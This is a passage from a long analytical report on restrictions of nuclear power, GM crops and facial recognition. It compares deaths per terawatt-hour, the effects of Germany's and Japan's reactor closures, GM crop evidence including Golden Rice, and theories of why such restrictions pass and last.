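Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. In many of these states, the main argument for repeal was that reactors produce no carbon emissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts*. Illinois removed the last part of its ban in early 2026.

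New Jersey followed in April. Its coastal planning law had required a federally approved method of waste disposal since the 1970s, which amounted to a moratorium. The new law requires only safe storage that meets NRC rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). New plants no longer have to wait for a permanent means of disposal, which still does not exist.

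Democratic governors have turned to nuclear power partly because data centres are driving up demand for electricity, according to *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026). Weak demand helped to end the first wave of construction, so conditions have changed as well as opinion. Barry Rabe, a political scientist, told Tomich that billions of dollars in federal support also help explain the governors' interest. Gallup found that support for nuclear power among Democrats rose from 34% in 2016 to 46% in 2025.

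Eight states still had moratoriums in April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. Bloomberg Government reported in *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* that one New York senator planned to propose a new two-year pause just as the governor raised the state's nuclear target.

California's moratorium has lasted fifty years. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), written by opponents of nuclear power, counts about six failed attempts to get around it in the past twenty years. A committee killed another bill in April. In February, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon co-sponsored a bill to exempt reactor designs licensed since 2005 from the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). The Calderon bill that reached a Senate committee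 in June provided only for a study.

Federal rules are loosening as well. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*). Under that requirement, a dose that is legal today can become too high once someone finds an affordable way to reduce it. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that requires fewer environmental reviews of energy projects and makes them shorter (News From The States, 2026, *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews*). The law weakens the kind of review that the Calvert Cliffs ruling forced on the nuclear regulator.

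### Why repealing a ban does not bring the plants back

A closed reactor becomes harder to restart every year, as its staff find other jobs, its licence lapses and its owner cuts up the equipment. German owners have begun dismantling the last three reactors and have said they don't want to run them again. Belgium stopped the dismantling while some plants could perhaps still be saved. The Palisades plant in Michigan is coming back into service, but it closed only in 2022 and has a willing owner and government money.

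Building new reactors also depends on skills that disappear when nobody uses them. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt, instead of the expected $14 billion. Georgia never had a moratorium, and the plant used a licensing process that Congress and the NRC had simplified to avoid the delays of the 1970s. The builders still had to train workers and find suppliers, because the country had started building almost no reactors for three decades.

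Small modular reactors, which could be partly built in factories, are supposed to avoid this problem. The NRC issued the first American construction permit for one in September 2026, for a site in Tennessee (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). But the industry estimates that a 300-megawatt reactor in Italy would cost €3–6 billion, or €10,000–20,000 per kilowatt, which is no cheaper than Vogtle. Italy also still has no permanent site for the waste from the reactors it closed by 1990.

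Kentucky lifted its moratorium nine years ago and still has no nuclear plant. New Jersey is trying to avoid the same result by inviting companies to bid for at least 1,100 megawatts of new capacity. *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that customers will pay nothing until a plant produces electricity and will not pay for cost overruns. Developers will have to secure federal financing, and state regulators have until July 2028 to decide whether to accept any of the offers.

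## Did the limits on GM crops and nuclear power target the right risks?

Restricting a technology can do more harm than the technology itself, because people still need food and electricity and will get them some other way. One test is to compare the harm a restriction prevented with the harm done by whatever replaced the technology. Objections that aren't about physical harm need to be judged separately. For example, someone may want to know what is in their food, or refuse to live near a waste site, however safe it is.

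### Deaths per unit of electricity

Risks are easier to compare for electricity than for food, because researchers can estimate deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* counts deaths from accidents and air pollution.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
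|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by all the nuclear electricity the world produced between 1965 and 2021:

(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 ≈ 0.03

Most of the Fukushima deaths came from the strain of the evacuation on old and sick people, not from radiation. The Chernobyl number is disputed because it leaves out most of the cancers that low doses of radiation may have caused across Europe. A 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament predicted 30,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths. Using 60,000 instead of 433 raises the nuclear rate to about 0.64. That is well above the rates for wind and solar, but below the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal.

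The coal figure is probably too low for the world as a whole. It comes from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have good pollution controls, and Our World in Data suggests that the global rate could be four to nine times higher.

These rates mean that closing a reactor costs few lives if wind or solar power replaces it, and many if coal does.

### What replaced Germany's reactors?

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the reactor closures that Germany began in 2011. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict how much each power plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. Simply comparing the years before and after would have mixed the effects of the closures with those of new wind and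 solar farms and changing fuel prices.

| Source | Average change per year due to the closures |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 TWh |
| Hard coal | +28.5 TWh |
| Net imports | +10.2 TWh |
| Gas | +8.3 TWh |

Brown coal made up most of the remaining difference. The researchers then used each plant's emission rates and earlier studies of pollution and health to estimate the number of deaths. They found that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Valuing each at $7.9 million, a figure economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks, gives most of the total cost:

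1,100 × $7.9 million ≈ $8.7 billion

The total was about $12.2 billion a year after adding climate damage and higher operating costs and subtracting the savings on accident risk and waste.

The death toll is uncertain. When the researchers used readings from air-pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They preferred the higher figure because it covered more pollutants and used a better model of how pollution spreads. When the *Journal of the European Economic Association* published the study in 2022, the estimated total cost had fallen to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

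WePlanet (2026), a campaign group, puts deaths from the whole phase-out much higher, at 24,000. It assumes that fossil fuels, nearly all coal, replaced almost all the lost nuclear electricity. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports and gas replaced more of it than WePlanet assumes, so their estimate is more believable.

Coal had also replaced most of the lost power in the United States after safety problems closed two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in 1985. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that babies born afterward in the most polluted counties tended to weigh less.

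### Cold homes in Japan

Closing reactors can also kill people by making electricity more expensive. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors stopped operating and the country imported more fossil fuel to replace them, which raised electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths during very cold weather. Prices rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare regions with large and small increases.

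The first version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident. It estimated that the prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, and it attributed 1,232 deaths to the accident. The abstract of the published version omits this comparison. By Our World in Data's count of 2,314 deaths from Fukushima, the accident killed more people, but the estimate for prices covers only the 21 cities, which had less than a third of Japan's population.

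The finding that expensive electricity kills people in cold weather doesn't depend on that comparison. But a government could close reactors and still help poor and elderly people with their heating bills, so some of these deaths were due to how Japan handled the shutdown.

### What about waste, weapons and the worst accidents?

Deaths per terawatt-hour is an average over past years, but critics of nuclear power worry most about events that are rare or haven't happened yet.

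Large accidents are hard to average. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed 174 nuclear accidents and found that Fukushima alone accounted for 60% of all the damage in dollars. In their model of accidents since Three Mile Island, the chance that an accident causes more than x dollars of damage falls in proportion to x^(−0.55). Accidents ten times as costly are therefore only about 3.5 times as rare:

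10^0.55 ≈ 3.5

Each step up in accident size adds more to the expected loss than the step before, so the expected loss would be infinite if damage had no upper limit. Real accidents have a limit, but seventy years of experience cannot show where it is. That is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the average cost of nuclear accidents, including the one in the German study.

It still doesn't justify the German phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster in Germany would have to be for the closures to pay off. They assumed that the phase-out ended nuclear power ten years early and would therefore reduce nuclear output over 21 years. At $12 billion a year, it would cost about $250 billion. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the chance of such an accident would have to be one in three. They cite an estimate that an accident that size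 has a 50% chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors, so its own risk over 21 years was about 1% at most. Even at the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, the risk would have to be roughly 10% for the closures to pay off.

Like someone buying insurance, Germany could still have chosen to accept large losses to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe, but those losses would have included other people's lives.

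Waste adds little to the cost in these calculations. Estimates of the combined cost of waste and accident risk range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour, the benefits of the phase-out rose to only $2 billion a year. Such estimates depend heavily on how much weight economists give to people living thousands of years from now, but closing the reactors did not remove the waste they had already produced.

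Weapons are a more serious objection, because one nuclear war could kill more people than coal does. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller disagreed in 2017, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get nuclear weapons, partly because such programmes attract inspections and the threat of sanctions. The dispute matters for exports to countries that have no reactors yet, but it has little bearing on Germany, which had promised not to build nuclear weapons and was under international inspection.

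Supporters of the phase-out also point to the growth of renewables. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power. He said the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have once it gives up fossil fuels entirely. In a country that has closed its coal plants, the case for keeping reactors depends much more on cost and reliability than on preventing deaths.

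Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2011 and 2017, but output from coal hardly fell because much of the new power replaced nuclear power instead. Closing the reactors may have encouraged investment in renewables. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this by adding 30 terawatt-hours of renewable power a year, their estimate of the annual cost of the closures fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

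The anti-nuclear movement deserves some credit for cheap solar panels. The coalition that negotiated Germany's first nuclear phase-out also passed generous subsidies for renewable power in 2000, and German demand helped lower the price of panels worldwide. Cheaper panels may eventually prevent more deaths than the phase-out caused. But Germany could have kept the subsidies and closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones.

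### Are GM crops safe, and do they help farmers?

Nobody has shown that eating a GM crop on the market has killed anyone. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of about 900 studies. The review covered animal feeding trials, the chemical composition of the crops and trends in disease. Americans had been eating GM food for twenty years while western Europeans had eaten very little, so if it caused a serious illness, that illness should have become more common in North America than in Europe. The review found no such pattern for cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism or food allergies.

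This comparison could have missed a small effect, because Americans and Europeans differ in many other ways. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's twenty members had financial conflicts of interest that the review did not disclose. But the European Commission, which had no obvious reason to favour American seed companies, reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after funding 130 research projects.

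Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, reduced pesticide use by 37% and increased farmers' profits by 68%. Most of the improvement came from insect-resistant crops, which raised yields by 25% and cut pesticide use by 42%. Crops that tolerate weedkiller raised yields by only 9% and did not reduce the quantity of pesticide used.

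Comparing farmers who plant GM seeds with those who don't can overstate the benefit, because skilled farmers may adopt new seeds first and would have had better harvests anyway. A trial in Bangladesh avoided this problem by choosing at random which farmers got an insect-resistant GM eggplant. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues reported in 2021 that the eggplant raised yields by 51% and cut spending on pesticides by more than a third.

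The National Academies, by contrast, found no sign that GM crops had made average American yields rise faster. Both results can be true, because American farmers already controlled most insects with chemicals, so insect-resistant crops helped them mainly by reducing spraying. Farmers in poorer countries were losing much more to pests, and Klümper and Qaim found larger yield gains there.

Europe's restrictions therefore probably cost most European farmers little. Spain's GM maize, for example, resists a caterpillar that is a smaller problem further north. The restrictions may also have harmed poorer countries that worried about selling food to Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize from the United States during a food shortage, citing health risks and the danger to its exports. Aid agencies had to find other food for more than two million people.

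### How many lives did the delay to Golden Rice cost?

Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes infections more likely to kill them. Scientists announced the rice in 2000. In 2016, more than a hundred Nobel laureates asked in a letter whether opposing it was a "crime against humanity".

The best-known estimate, from Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman's *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), is that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. A single death at age three adds many decades to that total. The result depends on how much rice people would have eaten and how well their bodies would have used the beta-carotene. An earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues (2006) found that Golden Rice could reduce the harm from vitamin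 A deficiency in India by 59% on optimistic assumptions, but only 9% on pessimistic ones.

The larger problem is the assumption that Golden Rice was ready. The version announced in 2000 had at most 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related compounds per gram, and one with up to 37 did not appear until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to get good yields from the rice and that opponents were not the main cause of the delay. The share of young Filipino children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules.

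Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed regulation for the delay. Governments approve a particular insertion of genes, called an event, so developers had to choose one early and could not easily switch if it performed badly in the field. This could have slowed the breeding even without a formal refusal. But the Philippine Court of Appeals' *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* records that the developers did not apply for permission to use Golden Rice as food until February 2017. The opponents' protest letter followed that April, so it is hard to blame the opponents for the whole delay since 2000.

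Opponents of golden rice are more clearly responsible for its current delay. The Philippines approved commercial planting in July 2021, and regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice safe to eat, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit because of "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" and demanded proof of safety, the Daily Tribune reported in *DA no comment on CA's GMO verdict* (2024). Greenpeace (2024) called the ruling "a monumental win for Filipino farmers".

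That August the court narrowed its order to Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop the rice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the order. In December 2025 the ban was still in force and the case under review, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). No final ruling has been reported since.

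The court demanded certainty about the effects of growing the rice but not about the effects of stopping it, which also has risks for children who lack vitamin A. The result is also odd because Filipino farmers still grow about 741,000 hectares of GM maize.

### What did critics of GM crops get right?

Weeds became resistant to glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup. Farmers who grew crops that tolerate glyphosate could spray whole fields with it year after year, and the few weeds that survived produced the next generation. Monsanto scientists argued in 1997 that resistance was unlikely to spread, but by 2000 a resistant weed had appeared in soya fields in Delaware. The National Academies later called resistant weeds a major problem for farmers.

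Edward Perry and colleagues (2016) found that American farmers who planted glyphosate-tolerant soya used 28% more herbicide by weight than those who didn't. That doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because glyphosate is less toxic than many of the chemicals it replaced. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but American and European regulators disagreed. Whoever is right, this risk comes from the herbicide, so a rule about herbicides would address it better than a ban on moving genes between species.

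Seed companies then sold soya that tolerates an older weedkiller, dicamba, which can drift onto neighbouring farms. In 2017 drifting dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of American soya. The neighbouring farmers got none of the benefit and had not agreed to the risk.

Critics were also right that a few companies would dominate the seed market. By 2020, Corteva and Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, supplied the seed for about two-thirds or more of American maize and soya fields, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Seed prices for the main GM crops rose by an average of 463% between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose by 56%. Some of the increase paid for better seed. Patents also stop farmers from saving seed for the next year.

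Strict regulation may have made this worse. A seed-industry survey in 2011 put the cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for testing and approval. Large companies can pay that, but universities and small breeders usually can't.

### Why evidence on safety does not settle the argument

Objections to a technology may sound alike but need very different answers.

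| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| GM food makes people ill | Studies of health; they have found no such effect |
| Weeds will become resistant | Studies of fields; this happened |
| Shoppers should know what they are buying | A label |
| A few companies will own the seed | Competition law, cheaper licences or public breeding |
| A town should be able to refuse nuclear waste | A right to refuse, or an offer the town accepts |

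In 2016, a National Academies committee did not think that public health justified compulsory labels for GM food, but said that labelling also involved value choices that a technical assessment could not settle. For example, a vegetarian wants to know whether a soup contains beef stock even if the stock is safe.

A trial of Golden Rice shows how consent can matter apart from safety. In 2012 researchers reported that a bowl of the rice gave Chinese schoolchildren about 60% of their daily vitamin A requirement. Chinese investigators found that the parents had not been told the rice was genetically modified, and the journal retracted the article in 2015 because the researchers could not prove they had obtained proper consent. Nobody showed that the rice had harmed the children or that the measurements were wrong.

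In April 2026 the Philippines approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that critics raised health risks, but also warned that corporate seeds could trap small farmers in debt and argued that poor nutrition comes from poverty and low wages. The worry about ownership applies more to American soya than to this rice, which two public-interest research institutes developed. The argument about poverty is stronger, but higher wages in ten years may not help a child who lacks iron now.

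Supporters can also damage trust in the process. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event on GM crops for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court. ISAAA, which promotes the crops, organised it with an industry association and took the judges to a seed plant. Such events may help judges understand the science, but opponents have good reason to object to such close contact between judges and promoters of the crops.

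Fairness is another argument against the restrictions. People near German coal plants did not agree to breathe more smoke so that people near reactors could feel safer, and some of the smoke drifted into other countries, where people had no vote in Germany. The demand for consent is legitimate, but a ban does not meet it by shifting the harm to people who have not consented.

Giving people a real choice can work better than giving them more reassurance about safety. Finnish law lets a municipality veto a nuclear waste site, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20–7 to accept one. In 2002 the US Congress overrode the Nevada governor's veto of a site at Yucca Mountain, and the project has since stalled. Eurajoki already had reactors that brought jobs and tax revenue, so the right to refuse was not the only difference.

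## What makes a restriction on a technology last?

How long a restriction lasts seems to have little to do with whether it made people safer. Germany's nuclear phase-out probably cost more lives than it saved, yet it survived a government's attempt to postpone it. New Orleans lifted its ban on facial recognition although the police could not name a crime the software had solved. Researchers have written much more about why people turn against a technology than about what happens to the law afterwards.

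### Why some risks frighten people more than others

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised years of research on public fear in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. In another study, of 81 hazards, two sets of qualities accounted for most of the differences in how people saw them. One was dread, which people feel about hazards that they cannot control, did not choose and think could kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is greatest for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. People wanted the strictest rules for the hazards they dreaded most.

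Nuclear power scored high on dread, and genetic engineering was among the least familiar hazards. Facial recognition fits this pattern less well, because campaigners in San Francisco feared a government that could track people's movements rather than a catastrophe.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) asked why an accident that kills nobody can have enormous consequences. Their main example was Three Mile Island. They compared society to a chain of amplifiers, in which scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends pass on information about a risk, emphasising some parts and leaving out others. The information becomes more alarming if there is a lot of it, if experts argue about it, if somebody dramatises it or if it brings a powerful image to mind, such as a mushroom cloud.

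The damage can then spread to people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made the cheese.

People also react to what an accident seems to reveal about a technology. A train crash can kill many passengers and change little, because everyone understands trains, whereas a small reactor accident suggests that nobody has the technology under control. The same process can dampen fear, as it did with smoking and with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Kasperson and colleagues offered a framework, not a tested theory, and left open whether it could predict the next controversy. Nevada's nuclear waste office paid for part of the work while the state was fighting the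 burial site at Yucca Mountain.

### How an accident becomes a law

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that makes voters and politicians pay attention to a problem a "focusing event". *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over an oil spill cleanup law until the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and everyone could see the damage. According to the book, Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. That may be true of Congress, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules for every American plant after the accident, so an event can tighten regulation without producing a new law.

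Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a mistaken fear can spread among sensible people. We judge a danger partly by how easily we can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. People who know little about a risk also copy what others seem to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Alarming examples then become more common in public discussion and persuade more people, a process Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade. They think a cascade can also do good, when a campaign draws attention to a real but neglected problem.

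Copying can mislead a group even when each person reasons well. In a simple version of the economic models behind their argument, each person gets a private hint about whether a technology is dangerous, and each hint has a 60% chance of being right. People announce their opinions one after another. If the first two both announce the wrong opinion, a third person with a correct hint has two opinions against his one and goes along with them, as does everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the group ends up wrong is the chance of two wrong hints divided by the chance of two matching ones:

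0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31

A large group that pooled all its hints would almost never be wrong.

Cascades could also help a restriction last. Once most people seem to agree, a doubter who speaks up becomes unpopular and changes nothing, so a policy can remain after the evidence for it is gone. But Kuran and Sunstein also write that a minor shock can expose hidden doubts and reverse the consensus. A theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute, and this one doesn't explain why Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 although most people told pollsters that this was wrong. The doubters weren't hiding their views, so something other than social pressure must have kept the policy in place.

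*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) objects to treating public fear mainly as a mistake. It reviews a later book by Sunstein, who wanted to give experts shielded from politics more power over risks. The review argues that people judge risks partly by their idea of a good society. Experts can correct a wrong number, but they have no special authority over disagreements about what a good society is. The dispute about facial recognition supports this criticism, because better software does not reassure someone who objects to tracking.

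### Why some reforms survive

These theories mostly concern how a restriction comes about, whereas Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), studied what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. His cases were laws meant to benefit the general public, often against the interests of organised groups. The groups that lose when such a law passes can try to undo it once the public stops paying attention. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes and used the money to lower tax rates. Kamarck writes in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of the book, that by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform.

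Some reforms collapse much faster. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged them higher premiums. Wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had, and Congress repealed the law almost immediately. Airline deregulation, by contrast, has lasted since 1978 because it destroyed the system that had protected the established airlines, leaving them little to go back to.

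Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the old alliances and gives other people a stake in the new arrangement. He disagrees with political scientists who think a law's survival depends on the coalition that passed it. Germany's experience supports him, because the coalition that passed the 2002 nuclear phase-out had been out of power for six years when Angela Merkel returned to roughly its timetable. New Orleans fits the other view better, since Jason Williams, who drafted the ban, was praising facial recognition less than two years later. New laws don't always win the supporters they need, and in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer argue that other scholars have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies are.

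### Nine restrictions and six conditions

These theories and the histories of the three technologies suggest six conditions that might help a restriction last:

- A trigger event made the danger vivid.
- An organised movement was already in place.
- Users and customers saw little benefit in the technology.
- They had a cheap substitute.
- The people who gained from the technology were weak or divided.
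- The law made repeal hard.

In the repeal column, "yes" means ending the restriction took more than an ordinary law, "partly" means an ordinary state or national law was enough, and "no" means a city council could end it alone.

| Restriction | Trigger event | Movement | Little visible benefit | Cheap substitute | Weak beneficiaries | Hard to repeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, face recognition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Stands; no serious repeal attempt |
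| New Orleans, face recognition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Reversed after 19 months |
| Virginia, face recognition | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | Partly | Replaced after a year |
| Illinois, biometric data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Lasted; damages limited |
| Europe, growing GM crops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Vermont, GM labels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Overridden within a month |
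| Germany, nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Lasted |
| California, new reactors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lasted |
| Italy, nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted; now loosening |

Several of these scores are debatable. The table counts the large benefit that police and businesses in New Orleans expected from face searches, even though nobody had shown one. How much organised campaigning contributed to Virginia's ban is unclear. Vermont's food companies had a cheap substitute in the sense that they could print the label. Italy's parliament could pass a new nuclear law, but opponents could force a referendum on it, as they did in 2011.

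Trigger events and movements don't distinguish the restrictions that lasted from those that didn't. New Orleans had both and still repealed its ban, while Illinois's law has lasted eighteen years with hardly any public campaign behind it. Every restricted technology in the table had at least a partial substitute, so the table can't show whether a restriction would last without one.

The strength of the beneficiaries matches the outcomes best. None of the five restrictions with weak or partly weak beneficiaries has fallen. Of the four with strong ones, only the Illinois law survived. There are 84 ways to choose three restrictions out of nine, and in only four of them do all three have strong beneficiaries. If strength made no difference, a pattern this neat would therefore be unlikely:

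4 ÷ 84 ≈ 5%

That isn't strong evidence. With six conditions to choose from, one could easily match this well by luck. The cases also influenced each other, and it is easy to call a group weak once it has lost. In late 2010 Germany's nuclear companies had just won longer lives for their reactors, and most people would have called them strong. Scoring them as strong raises the 5% to 12%.

A lack of visible benefit predicts almost as well which restrictions last. Both restrictions on something that users thought valuable fell, but so did Vermont's, although shoppers could see no benefit from GM ingredients. The rules on repeal seem to matter most when they make a restriction very hard or very easy to end. Both restrictions that needed more than an ordinary law to repeal them have lasted for decades. California's moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras, which isn't in the table, had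 the weakest protection of all. It was set to expire automatically, as CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* noted.

### Germany and France after Fukushima

Comparing similar places can show more than comparing very different ones. Germany and France both reacted to the Fukushima accident in March 2011, so the accident alone can't explain why Germany closed its reactors and France kept most of its.

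French reactors produced about three-quarters of the country's electricity, compared with a little over a fifth in Germany, and France had few coal plants to use instead. The French state also owned most of EDF, the company that ran the reactors, so a phase-out would have destroyed the value of the government's own property. Germany had coal, an earlier phase-out timetable it could return to, and a strong Green party.

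France passed a restriction on nuclear power, but it did not last. François Hollande became president in 2012 after promising to cut the nuclear share of electricity to half by 2025, and parliament wrote that target into law in 2015. Parliament postponed the deadline to 2035 in 2019 and dropped the target in 2023. France closed two reactors, both at Fessenheim, in 2020. The Fukushima disaster and a sympathetic president were enough to get the target passed, but nobody had a cheap way to replace that much electricity.

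This is the best evidence here that substitutes affect whether a restriction lasts. But France also had a stronger nuclear industry and a weaker anti-nuclear movement than Germany, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

### San Francisco and New Orleans as fear of crime rose

In 2022 San Francisco and New Orleans both had a ban that one council could repeal, a local campaign against surveillance and many voters worried about crime. San Franciscans were worried enough to recall their district attorney, Chesa Boudin, that June. New Orleans repealed its ban the following month, while San Francisco's supervisors kept theirs.

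The main difference was what the police wanted. New Orleans detectives had been getting face searches from other agencies, and their superintendent campaigned to get the searches back. "Technology is needed to solve these crimes," he told reporters, according to Reuters. San Francisco's police had lost little under their ban and asked for other tools instead.

New Orleans had plenty of other surveillance, so the availability of substitutes doesn't explain the difference. Since late 2017 the city had been setting up police cameras, licence-plate readers and a central monitoring room under a $40 million plan, according to The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*. The ban left all of this in place.

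However, Reuters reported that homicides in New Orleans were 67% higher over two years than over the previous two, while San Francisco had few murders by comparison. A similar rise in killings might have ended San Francisco's ban as well. But a ban can also end without one. Virginia's legislature gave up its ban after a year, even though the state's murder rate was far lower than New Orleans's. Reuters names the sponsor of the change as State Senator Scott Surovell, a Democrat from the suburbs of Washington, DC, where police had shut down their shared face-search system because of the ban.

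### Europe and the United States on GM crops

Shoppers in Europe and the United States had equally little to gain from GM crops, so the lack of visible benefit can't explain why only Europe kept them out of its fields.

Kuran and Sunstein noticed this contrast as it developed. By 1998, vandals were attacking so many GM crop test sites in Britain that the government was trying to hide their locations. Americans were fairly relaxed about GM food, perhaps because most did not know how much of it they were eating. In their view, a cascade had started in Europe but not in the United States, possibly by luck.

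But Americans soon had a scare of their own. In September 2000, campaigners found traces of StarLink, a GM maize, in taco shells. Regulators had approved it only for animals because they could not rule out that it caused allergies. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and the manufacturer withdrew StarLink from sale. Congress passed no restriction, and farmers kept planting other GM crops.

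By then many American farmers had something to lose from restrictions, and most food companies sided with them. In Europe, hardly any farmers had planted the crops, and supermarkets had turned against the crops. The approval rules strengthened both positions, since European governments could block a new crop by failing to agree. The comparison suggests that a restriction is more likely to last when the technology's beneficiaries are weak and when the rules are hard to change, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

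### Passing a restriction and keeping it

A trigger event and an organised movement help to get a restriction passed, and they often explain its timing, as in Germany after Fukushima and in New Orleans after a news site revealed in 2020 that detectives had used face searches. But attention fades, and the next shocking event may favour the other side, as the murders of 2022 favoured the police in New Orleans.

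Public opinion is also a poor predictor of whether a restriction will last. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food did not last, despite being popular. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors even though the decision was unpopular.

A restriction is easier to pass and to keep when few people use the technology, as was the case with face searches in San Francisco and new reactors in California. People often do not know that they would have benefited from the technology, so they do not campaign for projects that might have been built, such as a new reactor.

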